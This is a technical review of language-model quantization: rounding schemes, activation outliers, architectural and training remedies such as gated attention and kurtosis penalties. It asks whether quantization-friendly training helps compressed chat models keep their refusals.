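# Quantization-friendly training and whether it protects refusal in compressed language models

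## How quantization changes a model and why its refusals might change

Quantization compresses a neural network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Most of a large language model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. When the model runs, it multiplies the weights by activations, temporary numbers that depend on the input text. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per number. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of GPT-3's 175 billion weights at 16 bits as 350 GB, and 4-bit storage would cut this to roughly a quarter.

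Most chat models that run on laptops and phones are 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. People usually check only the capability of such a copy, according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). Those checks don't show whether the copy still refuses the requests that the original refused.

Some training methods make a model easier to quantize, either by preventing extreme values or by exposing the model to rounding during training. Engineers developed these methods to save memory and preserve accuracy, not to improve safety. They might still protect refusal, because a quantized model's behavior is less likely to change if the model differs less from the original.

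### Rounding to a grid

The most common scheme places numbers on an evenly spaced grid. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe it with a scale s, a zero point z and a bit width b. A number x becomes the integer

q = clip(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

and the computer later recovers an approximation of x as

x̂ = s · (q − z).

The scale, or quantization step, is the distance between neighboring values on the grid. The zero point is an integer that shifts the grid so that zero lands exactly on a grid value. Clipping moves any integer outside the allowed range to the nearer end of that range, which is 0 to 15 at 4 bits.

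Quantization moves a number inside the range by at most half a step when it rounds, but it clips a number outside the range to the nearest end of the grid, however far away that is. A larger step reduces clipping but makes the rounding coarser for all the other numbers.

The simplest rule avoids clipping by stretching the grid to cover all the data. *KurTail* (2025) gives the scale for a b-bit grid with a zero point as s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1). The symmetric version drops the zero point and uses signed integers, with s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1), which at 4 bits is the largest magnitude divided by 7.

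How many numbers share a step matters a great deal. One step can serve a whole tensor (an entire matrix of weights or activations), a single row, or a group of a few dozen neighboring values. Smaller groups are more accurate but take more storage, because each group needs its own scale. In Kaya's builds, 4-bit weights take 4.5 bits each in groups of 64 and 5 bits each in groups of 32. The GGUF files that the llama.cpp program runs also group weights into blocks. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes the older Q4_0 format as symmetric and Q4_1 as adding an offset for each block. The newer "K" formats nest small blocks, each with its own scale, inside super-blocks of 256 weights.

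### What gets rounded, and when

Weight-only quantization rounds the weights and leaves activations at 16 bits. The computer converts each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so the method saves memory and the time spent moving weights. In *QUIK*, Ashkboos, Markov and colleagues (2023) profiled a typical layer and found that moving data is the bottleneck when a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For long prompts, or many users at once, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and speeding it up requires both weights and activations in low precision. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both.

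GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ, the formats people download to run models at home, normally quantize only the weights. Training methods that reduce extreme activations therefore have limited benefit for these formats, because those methods mainly reduce the error from quantizing activations.

Most quantized copies come from post-training quantization (PTQ), which rounds a finished model without further training, using at most a small sample of text for calibration. Quantization-aware training (QAT) instead simulates the rounding during training. The forward pass uses rounded numbers, and the optimizer adjusts the underlying weights until the rounded model performs well. Rounding has no useful gradient, so QAT uses a substitute, usually the straight-through estimator. Because PTQ comes after all training, including the training that teaches a model to refuse, no later training repairs any damage it does.

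### What one outlier does

Take eight numbers between −1 and 1:

−1, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1

Signed 4-bit integers from −7 to 7 cover this range with a step of 1/7, about 0.14. The value 0.6 equals 4.2 steps, rounds to 4, and is restored as 4/7, about 0.57. None of the eight values changes by more than 0.06.

Adding a ninth number, 20, to the same group increases the step to 20/7, or about 2.86. Anything smaller than half a step rounds to zero, so all eight original numbers become zero, while the 20 is recovered exactly.

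Clipping at 1 would keep the eight small numbers precise but turn the 20 into a 1, which is a bad tradeoff if the next layer depends on the 20. Giving the 20 its own step size is better. Small groups do roughly this for weights, since an outlier in a group of 32 can reduce the precision of only 31 other weights.

Activations are harder to quantize than weights. Their outliers tend to occur in particular coordinates, or channels. *SmoothQuant* (2022) reports that these outliers are about 100 times larger than most values and recur in the same channel at every token. A separate step for each token therefore helps little, because every token contains the outlier. If the largest value in the matrix is m, a channel whose largest value is m_i effectively gets only 256 · m_i / m of the 256 levels in an 8-bit grid, which came to two or three for ordinary channels. A separate step for each channel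 would solve this, but a layer's output is a sum over channels, and the hardware can take the step outside the sum only if all the terms share it. *OneComp* (2026) points out that activations also change with the input, so a step fixed in advance may not suit the next prompt.

Researchers mostly use two measures of how bad the outliers are. Excess kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

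excess kurtosis = mean of ((x − μ) / σ)^4 − 3

Here μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation, and subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a normal distribution. The max-to-median ratio (MMR), a simpler measure, is the largest magnitude in a vector divided by the median magnitude. Below are both measures for the numbers above and for a third case in which the outlier is 200 instead of 20.

| Vector | 4-bit step | Excess kurtosis | MMR |
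|---|---|---|---|
| Eight values | 0.14 | −1.1 | 2 |
| Eight values and 20 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 33 |
| Eight values and 200 | 28.6 | 4.1 | 333 |

The MMR rises with the tenfold larger outlier, while kurtosis barely changes. Kurtosis has a maximum that depends on the length of the vector, about 4.1 for nine numbers. Real layers have thousands of coordinates, so their maximum is far higher. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 in a conventionally trained model and 0.04 in one trained to have no outliers.

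Papers also define kurtosis differently. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) averages each channel's size over many inputs first, and subtracts neither the mean nor 3. This version ranges from 1 to the number of channels, and it gives 8.9 for the nine numbers where the standard formula gives 4.0. Kurtosis figures are therefore best compared only within one study.

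### How builds choose their rounded values

The default method rounds every weight to the nearest grid value. AWQ and GPTQ, the two best-known alternatives, are designed to preserve a layer's output instead of the individual weights.

AWQ relies on the fact that the few weights that multiply large activations matter much more than the rest. Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Plain rounding raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. Since mixed precision is awkward for hardware, AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor, which leaves their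 product unchanged. The rounding step usually stays the same size, so the division shrinks the effect of the rounding error on those weights. A factor of 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92. A factor of 4 did slightly worse because it began to enlarge the step for the weights rounded with them, so AWQ searches for a good compromise in each layer.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) keeps the grid fixed and searches for a better assignment of weights to grid values. For each layer, it seeks quantized weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W holds the original weights and X the layer's inputs on some sample text. The algorithm rounds one column of weights at a time, then adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of the new error as possible. Suppose the step is 1 and two weights of 0.4 always receive the same input. Plain rounding sends both to 0, so their combined contribution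 of 0.8 disappears. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and rounds that to 1. The second weight changes by 0.6 instead of 0.4, but the combined contribution is now 1, which is closer to the original 0.8.

Two quantized versions of the same model can therefore have the same number of bits but quite different rounding errors. Neither method gives refusals special weight, and refusals affect the result only if the sample text contains some.

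Rotation reduces the outliers themselves. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) multiplies the activations X by an orthogonal matrix Q, which turns a vector without changing its length, and multiplies the next weights W by Qᵀ. Because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, (XQ)(QᵀW) = XW, so the full-precision output is unchanged. The normalization between layers doesn't interfere because it divides by the vector's length, which Q preserves (any separate scaling of channels goes into the weights beforehand). QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so each new coordinate mixes all the old ones equally.

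For example, the vector (20, 1, 1, 1) quantizes to (20, 0, 0, 0) at 4 bits. A Hadamard rotation turns it into (11.5, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5), lowering its MMR from 20 to 1.2. Rounding that and rotating back gives about (20.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The large value is now slightly wrong, but the small ones are no longer rounded to zero. With 4,096 coordinates, the 20 would contribute only about 0.3 to each rotated coordinate.

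QuaRot raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 5.47 to 6.10 with weights, activations and the attention cache all at 4 bits. SmoothQuant, with weights and activations at 4 bits, raised it to 83.12. Rotating the 70-billion-parameter version took five minutes on one GPU, and GPTQ took another two hours. Any training method promoted for preventing outliers competes with QuaRot.

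### From rounding error to refusal

Developers first train a chat model to predict large amounts of text, then teach it to decline harmful requests in a stage called safety training. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and researchers often measure it with the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest test set. Both measures are necessary because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

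People who quantize models usually track perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a reference text. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is averaged over many tokens, it can miss a change that affects only a few.

Quantization may change whether a model refuses a request, because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose a model scores an apologetic opening slightly above a helpful one. If rounding reverses that order, the model opens with the helpful phrase, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from it. Rounding can also turn an answer into a refusal. In either case, perplexity on an encyclopedia article would hardly change.

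Individual replies are a poor guide to whether quantization has changed how often a model refuses. Kaya compared 8-bit builds of three small chat models with their originals, after filling in the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Average log-likelihood changed by at most 0.002 per token, yet the judged outcome changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts. These changes went in both directions, and the overall rates did not change significantly. Only a difference in the rate over many prompts therefore needs explaining.

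The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Many studies search replies for stock phrases of refusal. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that a typical keyword detector caught only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified. Their sample deliberately included cases known to cause errors, such as refusals with a curly apostrophe that the keyword list did not match, but the detector caught only 60% of the rest. Such errors are tolerable if the detector misses the same share of refusals before and after quantization, because they can then make a real difference look smaller but cannot create a false one. But if quantization changes how a model phrases its refusals, the measured refusal rate can fall even when the model is no less safe.

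Abbas and colleagues also separate failing to refuse from helping. Across eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, a corrected keyword detector measured a 4.7-point fall in refusal at 4 bits. Calibrating against the human labels reduced the estimated fall to 3.6 points, while harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. Presumably some of the difference came from replies that neither refused nor gave the user anything useful.

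### The hypothesis in three links

The case for expecting quantization-friendly training to protect refusal is a chain:

1. The training choice lowers the rounding error in the quantized copy.
2. Lower rounding error means less change in behavior.
3. Refusal is among the behaviors that the copy preserves.

Each link can fail while the other two hold.

Training may improve an outlier statistic without making the model more robust to rounding. The connection can be strong. At W4A4, Park and colleagues' outlier-free model had a perplexity of 19.4 and their conventional model about 100,000, though the two were nearly equal before quantization. But Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models to the same loss with six different optimizers and found that neither MMR nor kurtosis predicted accuracy after W4A4 rounding. Their explanation is that both statistics describe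 only one layer, whereas each layer of a quantized network also receives the errors of all the layers before it and may amplify or dampen them. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports a training run in which 4-bit performance collapsed while the kurtosis of the weights was falling. A method can also reduce error at W4A4 but do little for the weight-only file that people download.

A smaller rounding error does not necessarily change a model's behavior less. Rounding shifts the weights in a particular direction, and a small shift in a sensitive direction can affect behavior more than a large shift in another. Kaya's experiments suggest that this matters for refusal, which depended on the specific rounding error in a build, not only on its size.

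Finally, quantization can weaken a model's refusals without lowering its text quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found nine combinations of model and format in which refusal fell by 12 points or more while a measure of text quality held steady or improved. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found no significant loss of safety in 8-bit and NVFP4 (a 4-bit floating-point format) builds of the Beam model, whose original refused or redirected 88.90% of harmful requests. If ordinary quantization doesn't weaken a model's refusals, special training isn't needed to protect them.

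A direct test of all three links together would use two models that differ only in the training choice. Both would get the same safety training and the same quantization, and each one's refusal rate would then be compared with that of its own 16-bit original. Comparing only the two quantized models would not isolate the effect of quantization, because the training choice may already have changed how often the full-precision model refuses.

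## Where activation outliers come from and the architectures that prevent them

One way to reduce rounding error is to train a model that never develops extreme activations. Researchers have traced these outliers mainly to the transformer's attention and normalization. Changing either can shrink the largest activations tenfold or more with little loss of text quality. There is less evidence that this helps quantization, and most of that evidence comes from 8-bit quantization.

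A transformer represents each token as a vector of a few thousand coordinates, called its hidden state. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so a large value added by one block stays until a later block cancels it.

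### Outlier channels and massive activations

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) investigated why 8-bit quantization worked for small language models and failed for larger ones. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the tokens. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with such outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens with them rose from 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six coordinates. The change looks abrupt when plotted against model size but smooth when plotted against perplexity, which suggests that outliers grow as models get better at predicting text, not simply as they get larger.

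Setting these coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1 percent. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier coordinates at 16 bits and multiplied the other 99.9 percent at 8 bits. In a 13-billion-parameter model, ordinary 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 16.48, even with a separate step size for every token and every column of weights. Their method kept it at 12.45. The extra work can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

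These outliers are called outlier channels because they are extreme at most tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described rarer and much larger outliers. They called an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. Llama-2-7B has at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 activations they examined at a time. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. All four are in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Neither coordinate is among the model's ten outlier channels.

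Massive activations appear suddenly, after the second layer in Llama-2-7B, and stay nearly constant until close to the last layer. They also hardly vary with the input, so they behave like constants. Setting four of them to zero made the model's perplexity infinite, but replacing them with their average values left it unchanged at 5.47.

An outlier channel makes rounding coarser at nearly every token. When each token has its own quantization step, a massive activation does so only at the few tokens that contain it.

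### Magnitudes in current models

Most of this early work used models from 2023 or before. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 newer models on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activation ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Of the 24 models in their main comparison, 20 still had massive activations under the 2024 definition. Larger models usually had higher maxima than smaller ones in the same family, but differences between families were far larger. In only two pairs of similarly sized models, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models, and the training within each pair may have differed in other ways.

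Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed the maximum activation only modestly. It stayed at 7,968 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, rose from 13,248 to 13,312 at 7 billion, and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 at 32 billion. Most of a chat model's outliers therefore seem to come from pretraining, before the model is trained to refuse.

A model's maximum activation is only a rough guide to its rounding error. Chen and colleagues rounded one layer's activations to 8 bits in eight of the models. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has a low maximum, the signal was about 800 times as strong as the rounding noise (29.1 decibels). In most models with medium or high maxima, it was 10 to 25 times as strong. But two other Qwen3.5 models with low maxima had much lower ratios than Qwen3.5-0.8B, so the rest of the distribution also affects the error.

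### Attention heads with nothing to add

The best-known explanation of these outliers starts with attention. An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query vector q, which it compares with a key vector k_i from every token it can see. The softmax function turns the comparison scores, or logits, into weights:

p_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

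The dimension of the query and key vectors is d. The head's output is the weighted sum Σ p_i v_i, where v_i is the value vector of token i. The weights p_i are always positive and sum to 1.

That last property is a problem when a head has nothing useful to contribute. A head that responds to, say, unclosed brackets should add nothing to a sentence without brackets, but softmax still makes it distribute a full unit of weight. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed that outliers follow from this in four steps:

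1. The head learns to put nearly all its weight on a token that carries little information, such as a period or the first token, and to give that token a value vector close to zero. The weighted sum is then close to zero as well.
2. To take nearly all the weight, the chosen token needs a logit far above the others.
3. A normalization layer rescales each hidden state before attention, which limits how far any token can stand out. The preceding feed-forward block has to produce a very large value for enough of a difference to remain after rescaling.
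4. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the other tokens always keep a little weight. Training continues to push the logits apart, and the outliers grow.

A numerical example illustrates the second and fourth steps. Suppose a head attends over 1,000 ordinary tokens with equal logits and one uninformative token. Giving the uninformative token 99.9% of the weight requires a logit 13.8 higher than the rest, and 99.99% requires 16.1. Every further tenfold reduction in the leftover weight requires another 2.3, so no finite gap reaches 100%.

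Tokens that attract attention in this way are known as attention sinks, and they are very common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Bondarenko and colleagues based their account on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. More than 97% of its outliers fell on separators, periods and commas. In the head that matched the worst coordinate, those tokens received almost all the attention and had small value vectors. This is good evidence that outliers and this attention pattern occur together, but showing that one causes the other requires changing attention and retraining.

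### Clipped softmax, gates and learned sinks

Bondarenko and colleagues made two such changes, each of which lets a head output nothing without an extreme logit. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off the ends:

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, a weight p becomes 1.03p − 0.03, and any weight below about 0.029 is clipped to exactly zero. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, so training stops pushing the logits apart.

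Gated attention leaves softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small added network computes from the token's hidden state. When this number is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. The simplest version adds less than 0.009% to BERT's size.

They trained models both ways and rounded weights and activations to 8 bits (W8A8), with these results. BERT's perplexity measures how well it fills in missing words, so it can't be compared with that of the OPT models, which predict the next token.

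| Model | Attention | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity at W8A8 | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Standard | 4.49 | 1,294 | 735 |
| BERT-base | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 | 21.5 |
| BERT-base | Gated | 4.45 | 4.65 | 39.2 |
| OPT-125M | Standard | 15.84 | 21.18 | 340 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 | 63.2 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 15.55 | 16.02 | 8.7 |
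| OPT-350M | Standard | 13.19 | 37.52 | 253 |
| OPT-350M | Gated | 13.01 | 14.42 | 65.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | Standard | 12.13 | 989.6 | 428 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gated | 12.21 | 29.95 | 67.2 |

Clipped softmax worked very well on BERT, but on OPT-125M the quantized model performed worse with it than with standard softmax. It reduced the largest activation by a factor of five while raising average kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the failure.

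A clipping cutoff that suits short texts removes too much from long ones, because the average attention weight is 1 divided by the number of tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues suggested setting γ to between −2/T and −4/T for a maximum length of T tokens. Liao and Monz (2024) found in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* that clipped softmax lowered performance at full precision. They revised the function so that its normalization doesn't depend on sequence length, which often differs between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their version also worked for models that predict the next token.

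Gating helped every model in the table, but less completely as the models grew. At 1.3 billion parameters, rounding still more than doubled the gated model's perplexity. The standard model's huge degradation was partly due to a demanding quantization setup, which fixed the activation ranges in advance and rounded nearly every activation. In experiments by Dettmers and colleagues, 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a different 1.3-billion-parameter model only from 15.91 to 16.82 when each token and each column of weights had its own quantization step size, so gating would have had much less room to help.

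*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, later tested gates at a much larger scale, for reasons other than quantization. It compared more than 30 variants, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and ordinary models with 1.7 billion. The best design gives every coordinate of every head's output its own gate. In the 15-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. Extra experts with twice as many parameters as the gates improved it only to 5.964, so the gain did not come from size alone. The gates added less than 2% to running time. One gate per head was nearly as good (a largest activation of 98 and a perplexity of 5.792), with 1.6 million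 added parameters instead of 201 million.

Gates that ignored the current token reduced outliers much less. A gate with fixed, learned values left the largest activation at 471 and the first token's share of attention at 36.4%. This fits the attention account, since a head must be able to shut off for some tokens but not others. Qiu and colleagues reported no quantized results for these models in their main experiments, so the benefit for quantization at this scale is inferred from smaller activations.

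Another remedy is to add one learned key and one learned value to every attention head, independent of the text, so that the head can put unused attention there instead of on the first token. When Sun, Chen and colleagues did this in GPT-2, it eliminated massive activations without changing final performance. Placing an extra token at the start of every text didn't eliminate them. The researchers tested only a small model and didn't quantize it.

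One simple variant of softmax adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1. This may not be enough to prevent activation outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites earlier work in which this change removed the attention sink but left the massive activations in place.

### The role of normalization

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that removing massive activations need not weaken attention sinks, which suggests that these activations do not exist only to create sinks. The paper's explanation gives a larger role to where transformers normalize their hidden states.

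Most current models use a "pre-norm" design. Each block reads a normalized copy of the hidden state h and adds its output to the original:

h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h)), where RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

No coordinate of a block's normalized input can exceed √d, where d is the number of coordinates, but nothing limits what the block adds to the residual stream h. One or two early feed-forward blocks add the massive values, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign.

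Those early blocks multiply two projections of the same input, so their output can grow with the square of that input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the output for the affected coordinates in Llama-2-7B is roughly λ(s·h)², where h here is the normalized input, s is a particular direction and λ is a very large constant. A token triggers the outlier only if its vector points along s. The first token almost always does, because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. In the seven models they checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger further, to a single input coordinate whose position is fixed in each model.

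Normalization then shrinks the other coordinates to almost zero, which lets the next attention block use the outlier. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, where one is 2,000 and the rest are around 0.2, normalization reduces the large coordinate to 64 and the others to about 0.006. Any other token with the same outlier gets nearly the same vector, whatever it originally meant. The keys of these tokens are therefore almost identical, and heads can learn to attend to them by default.

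The example also suggests that massive activations hurt quantization mainly when tokens share a step size. If the whole matrix shares one signed 4-bit step, that step is 64/7, or about 9, and the coordinates of ordinary tokens, typically around 1 after normalization, all round to zero. If each token has its own step, only the token with the outlier loses its small coordinates, and they carried little information anyway.

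Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time to find out which ones matter. The sink ratio they report measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization, after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
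| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gates computed from the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gates with fixed, learned values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate can't shrink the others. Like the second normalization, it removed most of the outlier and left the sinks intact. Training only on later positions produced far fewer sinks but an outlier ten times larger. Attention sinks and massive activations can therefore each be reduced without reducing the other, and the third step of the attention account describes only one of the ways a sink can form. Of the changes in the table, only the gates removed both.

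None of the changes noticeably worsened perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not report results for quantized versions of these models, so the table does not directly show how the changes affect rounding error. They also did not test refusal.

In 2024, He and colleagues introduced the outlier-protected block, which has no normalization at its input. To keep training stable, the block scales down what it adds to the hidden state and normalizes only the queries and keys inside attention. They found that the design reduced outlier channels and improved 8-bit quantization without slowing training. Like most of the remedies here, the block requires pretraining from scratch, and it departs further from standard designs than a gate does.

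The nGPT architecture normalizes both weights and hidden states so that they lie on a sphere of radius 1. In May 2026, Fishman and colleagues studied training it in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. No coordinate of a hidden state can exceed 1, so a block can't build up a value in the thousands, but this limit alone doesn't rule out outliers. A vector with one coordinate near 1 and the rest near zero also lies on the sphere, and it is just as hard to round as the same vector multiplied by 1,000. Any rounding advantage must therefore come from how training on the sphere spreads values across coordinates.

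Both the architecture and the optimizer can cause outliers. Adam, the standard optimizer, promotes them. For their outlier-free model, Park and colleagues replaced Adam and also gave each normalization layer a single learned scale instead of one per channel.

### Artifact or function

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are necessary or an accidental result of a model's design. Zeroing four of them makes Llama-2-7B unusable, but other models have none and show no apparent loss in performance.

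Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that activation outliers arise by accident, because pre-norm lets large values accumulate and the model then learns to use them during training. Attention sinks do have a function. They switch off unneeded heads and favor nearby text, but a gate can do the same job.

Vemula argues that massive activations serve a function, based on an experiment designed to make them unnecessary. An ordinary hidden state is both the model's working memory and the source of its final answer, and massive activations might protect some information from being overwritten. Vemula therefore split the hidden state into a scratch vector, which blocks can write to and erase, and a protected vector, which they can only add to. By the end of training, the model predicts the next token from the protected vector alone. If the conflict between the two roles caused the massive activations,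 the protected vector should have none.

The protected vector still developed an outlier in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the vector's most extreme coordinate was 7.0 times the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 in a standard transformer. It was also 3.36 times larger at the first token than on average, compared with 1.01. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected vector raised the first-token ratio from 3.36 to 4.69. Vemula concludes that the model needs the feature and will rebuild it in whatever vector its answer is computed from.

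The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The split model kept softmax attention and normalized the input to every block, so the causes proposed in the other two accounts were still present. The protected vector is a sum of transformed copies of the scratch vector, and the transformation initially leaves the scratch vector unchanged. The protected vector's outlier was in the same coordinate as the scratch vector's, so it may have been carried over. The figure of 1.01 means that the standard model's outlier was about the same size at the first token as elsewhere, which makes it look more like an outlier channel than a massive activation.

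Vemula's own comparison model also provides counterevidence. Normalizing the queries and keys of a standard transformer reduced the extreme coordinate to 6.8 times the median and left perplexity about the same. That coordinate was weaker at the first token than on average (0.13). At least at this scale, a model can predict text equally well without a prominent outlier at the first token.

The conflict largely disappears once we distinguish training a model without massive activations from removing them afterward. A finished model depends on its massive activations because the rest of its weights developed around them. This dependence doesn't show that every model must develop them, and models trained with gates or learned sinks mostly did not. An attention head seems to need some way to contribute nothing or a constant, and a standard transformer has no easier way to do this than through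 massive activations. The largest model trained with gates or learned sinks has 15 billion parameters, so the outliers may still do something at greater scale that perplexity and standard benchmarks don't reveal.

For the weight-only quantized files that most people download, Vemula's quantization results may matter more than the dispute. Rounding only the weights did not raise perplexity at 8 bits and raised it by about 1.3 percent at 4 bits. The effect was indistinguishable across all four model designs, including the three that had reduced the outlier in the vector used for prediction by about three quarters.

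## Training penalties on heavy-tailed weights and activations

Developers can also discourage outliers without changing the architecture, by adding a term to the training loss:

L_total = L_task + λ · R

L_task measures how badly the model performs its task, such as predicting the next token. R measures how heavy the tails of certain tensors are, and the coefficient λ sets how much R adds to the total loss. Methods differ mainly in which tensors they penalize: the weights, the outputs of individual layers, or the hidden state after each block.

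Many of these penalties use a fourth power, so they can shrink a few extreme values while barely affecting the rest. With a fourth-power penalty, making a value ten times larger makes its gradient a thousand times larger. With ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squares, the gradient grows only tenfold.

A kurtosis penalty lowers K, the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the squared variance. For a symmetric distribution, the gradient of K is proportional to z(z² − K), where z is a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The penalty therefore moves values more than √K standard deviations from the mean inward and the others outward. In a normal distribution, the boundary is at about 1.7 standard deviations. Multiplying every value by 10 leaves kurtosis unchanged, so the penalty affects the shape of a distribution but doesn't limit how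 large its values are.

### KURE and the unknown quantizer

Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quantization*, introduced KURE, short for kurtosis regularization, which pushes the weights of each layer toward a uniform distribution:

R = average over layers of (Kurt(W_i) − 1.8)²

The target of 1.8 is the kurtosis of a uniform distribution (a normal distribution has 3). Uniform weights suit an evenly spaced grid because they use all its values about equally often. Normal weights cluster near zero, so a grid wide enough to cover their tails has many values that few weights use. With the best 4-bit step size for each distribution, uniform weights have about a third of the mean squared rounding error of normal weights with the same standard deviation.

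Shkolnik and colleagues designed KURE for developers who don't know how others will quantize their model. Quantization-aware training can fit a model too closely to one quantizer. When they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, for one 4-bit grid, changing the quantization step size by 2% cut its accuracy from 68.3% to less than 10%. With KURE added to the training, the loss was modest.

KURE also helped with post-training quantization. The table gives the ImageNet test accuracy of a larger classifier, ResNet-50. Each column covers one set of weights, quantized in several ways.

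| Precision | Without KURE | With KURE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| 4-bit weights only | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| 3-bit weights only | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| 2-bit weights only | 10.3% | 64.2% |
| W4A4 | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| W3A3 | 38.4% | 66.5% |

Some chips allow only quantization step sizes that are powers of two. Under that restriction, 4-bit accuracy fell from 71.8% to 63.6% without KURE and from 75.6% to 74.2% with it.

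The claim that uniform weights are less sensitive to a changed step is better supported by these experiments than by the accompanying proof. The proof evaluates the curvature of the error at an approximation to the best step and gets 0.5 for uniform weights. At the exact best 4-bit step, the same formula gives 8 for uniform weights, compared with about 1.5 for normal weights.

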